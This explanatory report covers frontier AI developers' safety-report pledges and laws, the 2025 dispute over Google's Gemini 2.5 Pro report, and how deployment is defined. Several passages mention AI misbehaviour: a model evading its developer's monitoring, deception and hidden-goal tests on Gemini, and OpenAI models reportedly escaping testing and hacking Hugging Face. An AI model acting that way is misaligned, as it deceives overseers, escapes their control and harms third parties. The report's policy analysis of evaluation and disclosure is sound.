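# What frontier AI developers must disclose about deployment, safety evaluation timing and outside testing

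## How frontier models are released and what developers promised to publish

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they release a new model, they usually also publish a document describing what the model can do, how it might cause serious harm and what the company has done about that. Companies call this document a model card or a system card, and "safety report" is a general term for both. In 2023 and 2024, developers promised governments that they would publish this kind of information. Since August 2025, a growing number of laws have made parts of that promise binding.

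Most of these promises and duties start when a company "releases" or "deploys" a model. But a model reaches more and more people over weeks or months, so a company can point to several different days as the release.

### From training to general availability

A developer first trains the model by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. The developer saves intermediate versions during training and can test any of them. It could also write a first report before training begins, setting out how much computing power it plans to use and what abilities it expects the model to have. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before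 and during training"?*, asked what a company should tell the public at that stage and what it should tell only trusted actors.

Internal deployment often follows, in which the company's own staff use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments, but nobody outside can use it. This stage has no fixed length, and some models never go beyond it. A report published at this point would reach the public before the model does. It could also cover dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model getting around its developer's monitoring.

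Around the same time, the developer may let outsiders test the model. Some are independent evaluators, meaning non-government organisations that test models or review a company's claims about risk. Others work for governments, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These testers get access to the model to examine it, not to use it as a product.

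External deployment comes next, often in two steps. In a limited preview, the developer opens the model to chosen customers, to a waiting list, or to anyone willing to use a model labeled "experimental". People do real work with the model at this stage, although the company may still describe it as unfinished. The 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a release of this kind. At general availability, the company offers the model to all its customers on ordinary terms, through an app or through a programming interface that lets other firms build on it. Some developers instead publish the weights for download, and they cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

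A developer could publish a safety report at any of these points, and each has drawbacks. Before training, the developer can offer only forecasts. During internal deployment it can test a real model, but later training may change that model and make the results out of date. A report on the first day of a preview gives outside users something to read before they rely on the model. If the developer waits for general availability, it can describe the final version and include what it learned in the preview, but by then many people may have used the model without any report. Since a developer can publish early and revise later, the fact that a model is unfinished is a better reason to update a report than to withhold it.

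### Safety evaluations and safety reports

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers might measure an ability, such as how well the model finds weaknesses in software, or watch for a tendency, such as deceiving its developer when deception would help it finish a task. They check safeguards by trying to talk the model into giving help it should refuse.

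Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It recruits people with no laboratory training and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Half of them have only web search, while the other half also have a copy of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who had which tools. If the group with only web search averages 30 points out of 100 and the group with the model averages 45, the model has added 15 points, and the developer compares that gain with a limit it chose beforehand. In its safety report, the developer would describe the test, give both averages, state whether the gain exceeded the limit and list any safeguards it added as a result.

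Readers of such a report need to know how many people were in each group, whether the tested model still refused requests, and whether the company tested the version it released or an earlier one. With six people in each group, a 15-point gap could easily be chance. If the developer had tested a version that still refused, a low score might have shown only that the refusals worked during the test, and a clever user might later get past them.

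The limit in this example would come from the company's safety framework, its published rules for judging and limiting severe risks from its models. METR, an independent evaluator, compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include thresholds at which an ability would pose severe risk, security for the weights, safeguards on deployed models, and conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models and changes from time to time, while a safety report applies the framework to one model. A company with an excellent framework can therefore still leave the public with no way of knowing how its newest model measured up.

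### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Developers made the first pledge in July 2023, when seven companies agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

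In the sixth commitment, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, though companies need to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They should also cover significant limits on the model's performance, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In the first commitment, the companies promised to test their models internally and externally, and to draw on independent experts for major public releases.

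The sixth commitment does not define a "significant" release. It also does not settle whether a preview for selected customers is "public", though a model that never leaves the company plainly falls outside. The scope clause limits the commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship model is in scope. If it means the day of each release, a company whose new model is less powerful than a rival's does not have to publish a report. The first reading is more plausible, because the clause names specific models and because the second would exempt a developer that was only slightly behind, but the wording allows both.

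The text only implies when the adversarial tests should happen. They are supposed to evaluate "the model's fitness for deployment", which makes sense only if the company runs them before it deploys the model. The text does not require the company to publish the results by then.

The second pledge came out of the AI summit in Seoul, held on 21 and 22 May 2024 according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,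 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs, three of which concern disclosure. Under paragraph I, companies promise to examine the dangers of their frontier models at every stage of a model's life. They will do this before they deploy a model and also, "as appropriate", before they train it and while training is under way. Under paragraph VII, they will "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above". They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but they should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

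In paragraph VIII, each company promises to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its safety framework and its adherence to that framework. The external actors may be governments, academics, civil society or the public. The words "if at all" mean that companies promise to disclose any outside testing but not to arrange it, so a company that involves no external actors can keep the promise by saying so.

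Under the wording of the Seoul commitments, a company could publish a general description of its methods once a year and claim to have complied. The spirit of the text is that a company should publish its risk assessment at about the time of deployment, since under paragraphs I and VII it must assess risk before deployment and be open about how it does so. The signatories also reaffirmed the existing practice of telling the public what their models can and cannot do and which uses suit them. That wording repeats the heading of the sixth White House commitment almost exactly, but the signatories left out the sentence beneath the heading, which promised a report for each significant release.

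Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text defines deployment or sets a date for publishing a safety report. The Seoul text's only deadline was for companies to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. Companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the drafters did not specify whether a state law would be enough.

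### The laws and whom they cover

Lawmakers identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, measured in operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The main EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American state laws use 10^26. Together, 10,000 chips that each carry out 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 in under twelve days and 10^26 in about 116.

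Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to match the most advanced models and so to pose "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This brings extra duties to evaluate the model and reduce its dangers. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, either of which can happen during training.

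California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. No official can extend the definition to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day need further legislation.

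California also classifies frontier developers by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore count as large because of its parent company's revenue, while an independent start-up with little revenue does not, however powerful its model. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model, but only large ones must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

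New York uses the same two thresholds in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also uses them in Senate Bill 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | Whom it covers | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra safety duties for models with systemic risk | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
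| EU Code of Practice | Companies that choose to sign it as a way of showing compliance with the Act | In use from August 2025, with a first year of leniency for signatories | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | The same groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
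| Illinois SB 315 | The same groups | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and outside audits from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

"Placing on the market" is the EU's term for first making a model available there in the course of business, paid or free. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company may show compliance by other adequate means. Companies that sign its safety provisions give a detailed Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but the public does not automatically see the report.

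Some of these rules have since changed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, then signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 that added the computing and revenue thresholds. In Europe, the AI Omnibus legislative package postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that it left the August 2026 date for general-purpose models unchanged.

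California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, may still change. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

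Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the newest of the three state laws, on 6 July 2026. The start date of its reporting duty is less clear than the table suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists transparency reports among the duties that begin in 2028. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 2028 date applies to the framework and the audit, but the clause on transparency reports has no date of its own. If the signed law kept that wording, developers would have to publish the reports from 1 January 2027, a year before they had to publish the frameworks that the risk summaries depend on.

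## The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro and other late safety reports of 2025

In March 2025 Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report, saying the release was experimental. For the next five months, journalists, campaigners and British parliamentarians argued with the company about whether it had kept its White House and Seoul pledges.

### From the launch to the full evaluations

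On 25 March 2025, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" in *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), calling it state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks. Developers could use the model immediately through Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. The announcement gave scores for mathematics, science and coding, but no safety information.

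That Saturday, 29 March, Google opened the model, still "experimental", to free users of the app. The company wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap", according to Li in *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*. TIME later put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

Within days of the launch, Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, became the first to accuse Google of breaking both its White House and Seoul promises. It argued that without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had run any safety tests.

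On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through internal evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was delayed because the release was experimental, an explanation TIME later recounted. She said Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Google would publish a model card, with the results of tests it had already run, when the model was ready for its production launch.

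This explanation doesn't fit the release well. Google had opened the model to all its free users five days earlier, so this was not a small trial, and the model seems not to have changed before the first safety report came out. That report, published on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, was a card for what Google now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". The performance scores in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came from the experimental version of 25 March. When Google revised the card in May, it added a footnote saying that the model it had been calling "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)".

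The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was also thin, at eight pages including the cover. Its safety results consisted mainly of five automated tests, each scored against an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google reported that violations of its content rules in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but not how common they still were. It said it had run evaluations under its safety framework before release but gave no results from them, and it mentioned no outside testers. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and a longer technical report would follow once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

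Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He guessed that Google might not have finished its tests before the release, or that it might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding the results until the model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Bankston's second guess fits what Doshi had said. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) also describes a practice consistent with that guess, in which Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

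Google published the fuller evaluations on 28 April, 34 days after the launch, when it expanded the card to 17 pages. For each of several dangers, Google's framework sets a "critical capability level", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level to give early warning. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as revised on 9 May, reports that the March model reached none of the critical levels but crossed one alert threshold, for help with high-impact cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if its help would cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. Google judged this with a new set of hacking challenges. The model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" meant the level of an experienced professional.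 Google thought that revisions over the next few months could lead to a model that reached the critical level, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

Results in the other areas were less worrying. On machine learning research tasks, the model achieved roughly 10 to 30% of what human experts do, and it passed 2 of 5 tests of whether it could pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion.

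If Google had published a report on 25 March, people who defend computer systems would have learned 34 days earlier that a widely available model had set off its developer's own warning about hacking. Publication would probably not have kept the model off the market, because an alert of this kind does not stop a release under Google's framework.

In the expanded card, Google now mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it reported only its own evaluations. Google had run multiple-choice tests on chemistry but no open-ended assessment by experts, and it noted that the outside testers covered the subject. Readers therefore had to trust that this outside testing had taken place and had found nothing alarming.

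The card also leaves Bankston's first guess partly open. Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It reasoned that if one model stays below an alert threshold, the models built before the next round of tests should stay below the critical level above it. A company using this reasoning could release a model before it had finished testing that model for dangerous capabilities. In the April card, Google listed its framework evaluations among those "held prior to release". In the May version, it removed the words "prior to release" and gave the framework evaluations their own section, with no dates. This may be only an editing change, but the card does not show when Google ran the tests.

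### The parliamentarians' letter

The campaign group PauseAI called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters for 30 June to demand that Google publish timely reports on its pre-deployment tests (PauseAI, 2025). This demand was narrower than the group's ultimate aim, a moratorium on frontier AI development.

Members of Parliament also questioned the British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, about Google's conduct. One asked what assessment ministers had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied on 7 July without giving an assessment. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest safety framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She had used the same words five days earlier when asked whether the government would discuss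 compliance with Google, according to Parallel Parliament.

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Press accounts that day counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories. The page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs and peers. They made three demands:

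1. Google should define deployment in line with common understanding, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for the safety evaluation reports of all future models.
3. For each release, it should say which government agencies and independent third parties are testing the model, and exactly when.

The letter says that a "minimal" card appeared after a month, but Google published the short card 22 days after the model's release. The letter also omits the dangerous-capability results that Google added on 28 April. Its complaint about outside testers was better founded, since Google had still not named any of them.

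In response, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments. The spokesperson said its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also named three of the testers for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Most readers of the spokesperson's statement would have assumed that UK AISI tested the model before release.

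*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a similar statement to Fortune, in which Google stood by its testing and reporting processes. Google partly met the third demand by naming three testers. It did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports in either statement.

### Whether Google broke a pledge

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, was sceptical of the letter when it came out. He pointed out that Google's Seoul promise to report publicly on its models did not require a report on the day of deployment. The White House commitment did not require one either, nor did the G7's voluntary code of conduct of October 2023, a third pledge that Nolan and Kahn (2025) cited against Google in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

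Stein-Perlman's critics answered that a promise means what a reasonable listener would take it to mean. Most listeners would expect a report on a new model when people begin to use it, because that is when the report is most useful. One critic added that if Google had wanted more time, it could have promised a report within, for instance, two months of release. This argument explains well why people felt misled, but the text of the promise gives no date, so on timing alone Stein-Perlman read it more accurately.

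Google's compliance with the White House pledge is harder to defend on content than on timing. Under the pledge, its reports were supposed to include the results of adversarial testing. Google stated in both the April and May cards that the results in its main safety table did not cover human red teaming, which is adversarial testing by specialists. It summarised some other safety tests in a sentence or two. Whether that was enough depends on how much detail "results" implies, but any shortfall would exist regardless of when the reports were due.

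Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments does set a deadline for risk assessment, which companies must do before they deploy a model. Google said it had done so, and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. The critics' case rested on outside testing. One of the letter's defenders said that a report a month late would not have troubled him much by itself, but that he was worried by the sign that Google had tested too little before release. Another thought it safe to assume that no outside tester had access before the launch, since UK AISI had none. That does not follow, because Google never said when three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, did their work. Paragraph I also asks companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", so PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claimed a breach only of the paragraph's spirit.

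PauseAI alleged that Google had explicitly breached paragraph VIII, the promise to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk. In April, Nolan and Kahn had asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got no answer. The first model card didn't mention outside testers, and the second mentioned them without naming them. According to PauseAI, the technical reports that followed up to June were no more specific. Google could not easily plead confidentiality, because in the text archived by AGORA the exception for sensitive commercial information is in paragraph VII, not paragraph VIII.

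Google could still argue that Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, and that it did give an explanation in August. It could also argue that the paragraph requires only a general account of how a company works with outsiders, not a list for each model. Both defences are strained, because a journalist asked about a particular model and Google declined to answer. For 157 days after the launch, the public could not find out whether any government had examined the model, which is the kind of information the paragraph is meant to make public. Google did not do what it had promised, although a court might hesitate over the word "explicit".

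After a critic laid out the argument about paragraph VIII and Google's admission about UK AISI, Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything behind it, and agreed that on balance Google DeepMind had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments in the case of Gemini 2.5. He kept his other objections. He suspected that he did not care much about these commitments, since he thought most of the risk came from models in use inside the companies. He also thought Google was an odd target because it was at worst the third-best company at publishing evaluation results, far ahead of Meta and xAI. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

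### Deep Research, Llama 4 and Grok 4

Other companies had different kinds of lapses that year. OpenAI's came first and was the most similar to Google's. According to TIME, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that does research for users, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. Google's first card took just as long. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, and it gave Transformer some information about the tests on request before publishing the report. Transformer still considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the most significant model anyone had released without safety information.

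Meta released Llama 4 in April and published a model card for it, but safety researchers criticised the card as too short and lacking in detail. Kahn and Nolan found it similar in both respects to Google's short one. Meta could therefore claim to have been prompt, but readers learned about as little from its card as from Google's first one.

xAI released Grok 4 in July. On 29 August TIME reported that the company had yet to release any safety report for it. Like Google and Meta, xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. It had not offered the public even a promise that a report was on the way, as Google had within eight days, or at least TIME mentioned none.

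OpenAI also published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. These cases make Google's conduct look less unusual. They also suggest that a rule about dates alone would have caught OpenAI and Google but not Meta.

### What Google did afterwards

Google became more careful with its next releases. In May 2025, while the dispute was still going on, it announced Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode for the model. Google said in *Gemini 2.5*, a post from that month, that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and advice from safety experts before a wider release. When it launched Gemini 3 that November, it again held back the Deep Think version and planned to give safety testers access before subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

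The main Gemini 3 model also had a better report. Google published a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), early enough for The Stack, a technology news site, to refer readers to it in its launch coverage. In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of Gemini 3 and announced a broader research agreement with the institute. A parliamentary question in January 2026 was premised on UK AISI having received Gemini 3 before deployment. The minister who answered neither confirmed nor denied this, and declined to say which models the institute had access to (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

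Google does not appear to have turned this practice into a rule. Google DeepMind has issued two new versions of its safety framework since the letter, in September 2025 and April 2026. On its public page about the framework, the company points readers to the safety reports but sets no deadline for them and does not say whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

Early in 2026 a similar argument broke out over an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google released without new safety results. This time Google did not call the release experimental. It said that the upgrade did not require a fresh assessment under the framework, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them soon. It then published a brief summary with the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

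## When a release to outsiders counts as deployment

Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and report on it later partly because neither of its pledges defined deployment. California and New York have since defined the word by law, and the EU uses a related term, "placing on the market". Under all of these rules, whether a developer must report depends on what kind of access it has given outsiders, how powerful the model is, and how new or changed it is. A developer that has clearly given the kind of access that counts can still avoid a report, or need only a shorter one, if its model isn't powerful enough, or new or changed enough.

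### How the definitions work

PauseAI UK offered the simplest definition in its letter to Demis Hassabis, saying that a company has deployed a model "when anyone on the internet can use" it. Under this test, it doesn't matter what the company calls the release. But a model open only to 5,000 paying companies might not count as deployed, because the test depends entirely on public access. PauseAI UK didn't need to settle that case, since its letter concerned a model that anyone could use.

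Under the wider test in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Making it available to one outsider is enough, even if that outsider pays nothing and has not yet used the model. The four purposes cover the usual kinds of release, because people use a model through an app, other firms combine it with their software through a programming interface, and anyone who downloads the weights can copy and modify them.

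The legislature left "third party" undefined. A company's own staff are clearly not third parties and an unrelated customer clearly is, but a sister company under the same parent is a harder case. The law defines "affiliate" for adding up a developer's revenue, so the definition does not settle whether giving a model to an affiliate is deployment.

Access does not count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can send an unreleased model to an independent evaluator, or to contractors who help train it, without first publishing a report. The exception does not limit the number of recipients or how long they keep access, so its scope depends largely on the meaning of "primary". Google said it used experimental releases to collect feedback and improve its models, which a company could describe as development. But a court would probably see feedback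 from users of a free app as a side benefit, because people open the app to get help with their own tasks. A preview for thirty software firms that had agreed to report every fault would be a closer case, especially if those firms were also building products with the model.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, defines deployment almost word for word as California does, including the exception. Under an earlier version of the act, which the Senate also published, a developer deployed a model if it used the model itself or made it "foreseeably available" to others, so a company could have deployed a model that no outsider ever used. The legislature dropped internal use from the definition when it adopted California's wording.

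New York authorised a new office in its Department of Financial Services to write rules for carrying out the act, and the office could use them to settle doubtful cases, such as when a preview is mainly for evaluation. California's Department of Technology reviews some definitions each year, but not the definition of "deploy".

In the EU, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples. Six are ways of supplying the model directly: a software library, a programming interface, a public download repository, a physical copy, a cloud service, and a copy installed on a customer's own machines. In two others, the company builds the model into a web chatbot or a mobile app.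 In the ninth, the company keeps the model in-house but uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The EU's test is tied to its own territory. A company that launches a model in the United States in March and in Europe in June places it on the EU market in June. The company does not fully control that date, because a firm outside the EU that it supplies with the model could sell a product containing it to Europeans. The Commission would then hold the original developer responsible for the model unless the developer had clearly ruled out its distribution and use in the EU. If it had, the firm selling the product would take on the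 developer's duties.

The EU definition has no exception for evaluators and probably does not need one. The AI Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and a developer that lends a model to a tester is not ordinarily supplying it as a business. Labelling a free app "experimental" would not keep it within this exclusion, because the exclusion ends once the company supplies the model commercially, and free supply can be commercial.

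In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed another definition in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their bill, a developer deploys a system by releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The definition explicitly includes open-source releases and makes no exception for evaluators, so sending a model to METR would count. The bill also attaches a heavier consequence to deployment than a duty to publish, because a developer could not deploy a system for commercial use without taking part in a federal testing programme. The fine for breaking that rule would be at least $1 million a day.

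The bill includes anyone who would "otherwise provide access", and an app provides access. But the word "custody" leaves room for a weak argument that releasing a model through an app doesn't count. Because the weights stay on the developer's computers, a company might argue that the system never left its custody and that only handing over the weights would count. The senators could have been clearer, since this point would decide whether the bill covers most commercial releases.

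Developers' own safety frameworks have drawn the line differently. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, in force when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, required a governance body's approval before "general availability" of a model that had reached a critical capability level. That wording fits Google's view that an experimental release came before the event that mattered. Google has since replaced that framework twice. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applied to every frontier model the company planned to deploy externally, with no separate category for previews.

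### Seven kinds of release

The table applies four of these tests to seven kinds of release, assuming the model is large enough for the laws to cover it.

| Release | Public access | California and New York | EU | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free app labelled "experimental" | Deployed | Deployed, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | On the market once people in the EU can use it | Deployed, if online access counts |
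| Access for selected users only | Not deployed | Deployed, if they mainly use it for their own work | On the market, if the supply is commercial and reaches the EU | Deployed, if online access counts |
| Copy given only to an evaluator | Not deployed | Not deployed | Probably not on the market | Deployed |
| New product built on an existing model | Deployed, if anyone can use it | Deployed, but no new report if the model is essentially the same | No new event, if the model is already on the market | Deployed, if online access counts |
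| Updated version of a model | Deployed, if anyone can use it | Deployed, but a new report only if "substantially modified" | The same model, though its Model Report may need an update | Deployed, if online access counts |
| Downloadable weights | Deployed | Deployed | On the market, if not there already | Deployed |
| Never-released model that powers a customer service | Unclear | Unclear | On the market, if essential to the service | Unclear |

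Releases to selected users matter more now because developers withhold some of their strongest models from the public. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026, only selected users could use it. Google had deployed the model under California's wording, unless those users had access mainly to help develop or test it, but not under PauseAI UK's. In their letter, the campaigners had asked Google for less on this point than California wrote into law a month later.

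Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for access. The same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, is available to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2. Both releases count as deployments under California law, but if a company described only the public version in its report, readers would learn little about the version with fewer protections. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) allows versions with different safeguards to belong to one model, but requires the developer to list in its Model Report every version it offers and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. California requires a summary of the risk assessments for "the frontier model" and does not mention versions in that requirement.

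The disclosure duties for a new product depend largely on who makes it. If OpenAI built a shopping assistant on a model it had already released and reported on, it would be deploying that model again, but a report is due only for a new or substantially modified model. If an unrelated shop built the assistant, the shop would have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, firms that only use, license, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers.

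Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, an outside firm that retrains a model generally becomes responsible for the modified version if the retraining uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the firm's changes would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. In California, a firm counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the law does not cover someone who spends a few thousand dollars adapting a downloaded frontier model.

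Publishing weights is deployment under every definition, but it may not require a new report if the model is already available. A developer might offer a model through an app in January, with a transparency report, and post the same weights for download in June. The June release is a second deployment, but the developer could argue that California requires no further report because the model is not new and its weights have not changed. The danger is much greater after June, because anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.

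The last row of the table covers a company that keeps a model to itself but relies on it to serve customers. If customers type questions to the model and read its answers, they are using it in the ordinary sense, and California's definition probably applies even if the company never names the model. If the model works in the background, for example by ranking complaints for human review, customers receive the service without using the model. The Commission would count both arrangements if the model was essential to the service. California law is less explicit, so a developer that used an unreleased model in the background to serve the public could reasonably claim not to have deployed it.

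### Whether the model needs its own report

A company can clearly deploy a model and still publish no report on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. OpenAI released the model to software developers in April 2025, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". The next month, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, then explained the decision further, saying that the model brought no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already released with a system card.

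OpenAI used "frontier" to mean the most capable models available. California and New York instead define the term by the amount of computing used in training. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report even if it already sells a more capable one, so OpenAI's reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 would not be valid under either law. A model trained with less computing is exempt, however capable it is. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model exceeded the threshold.

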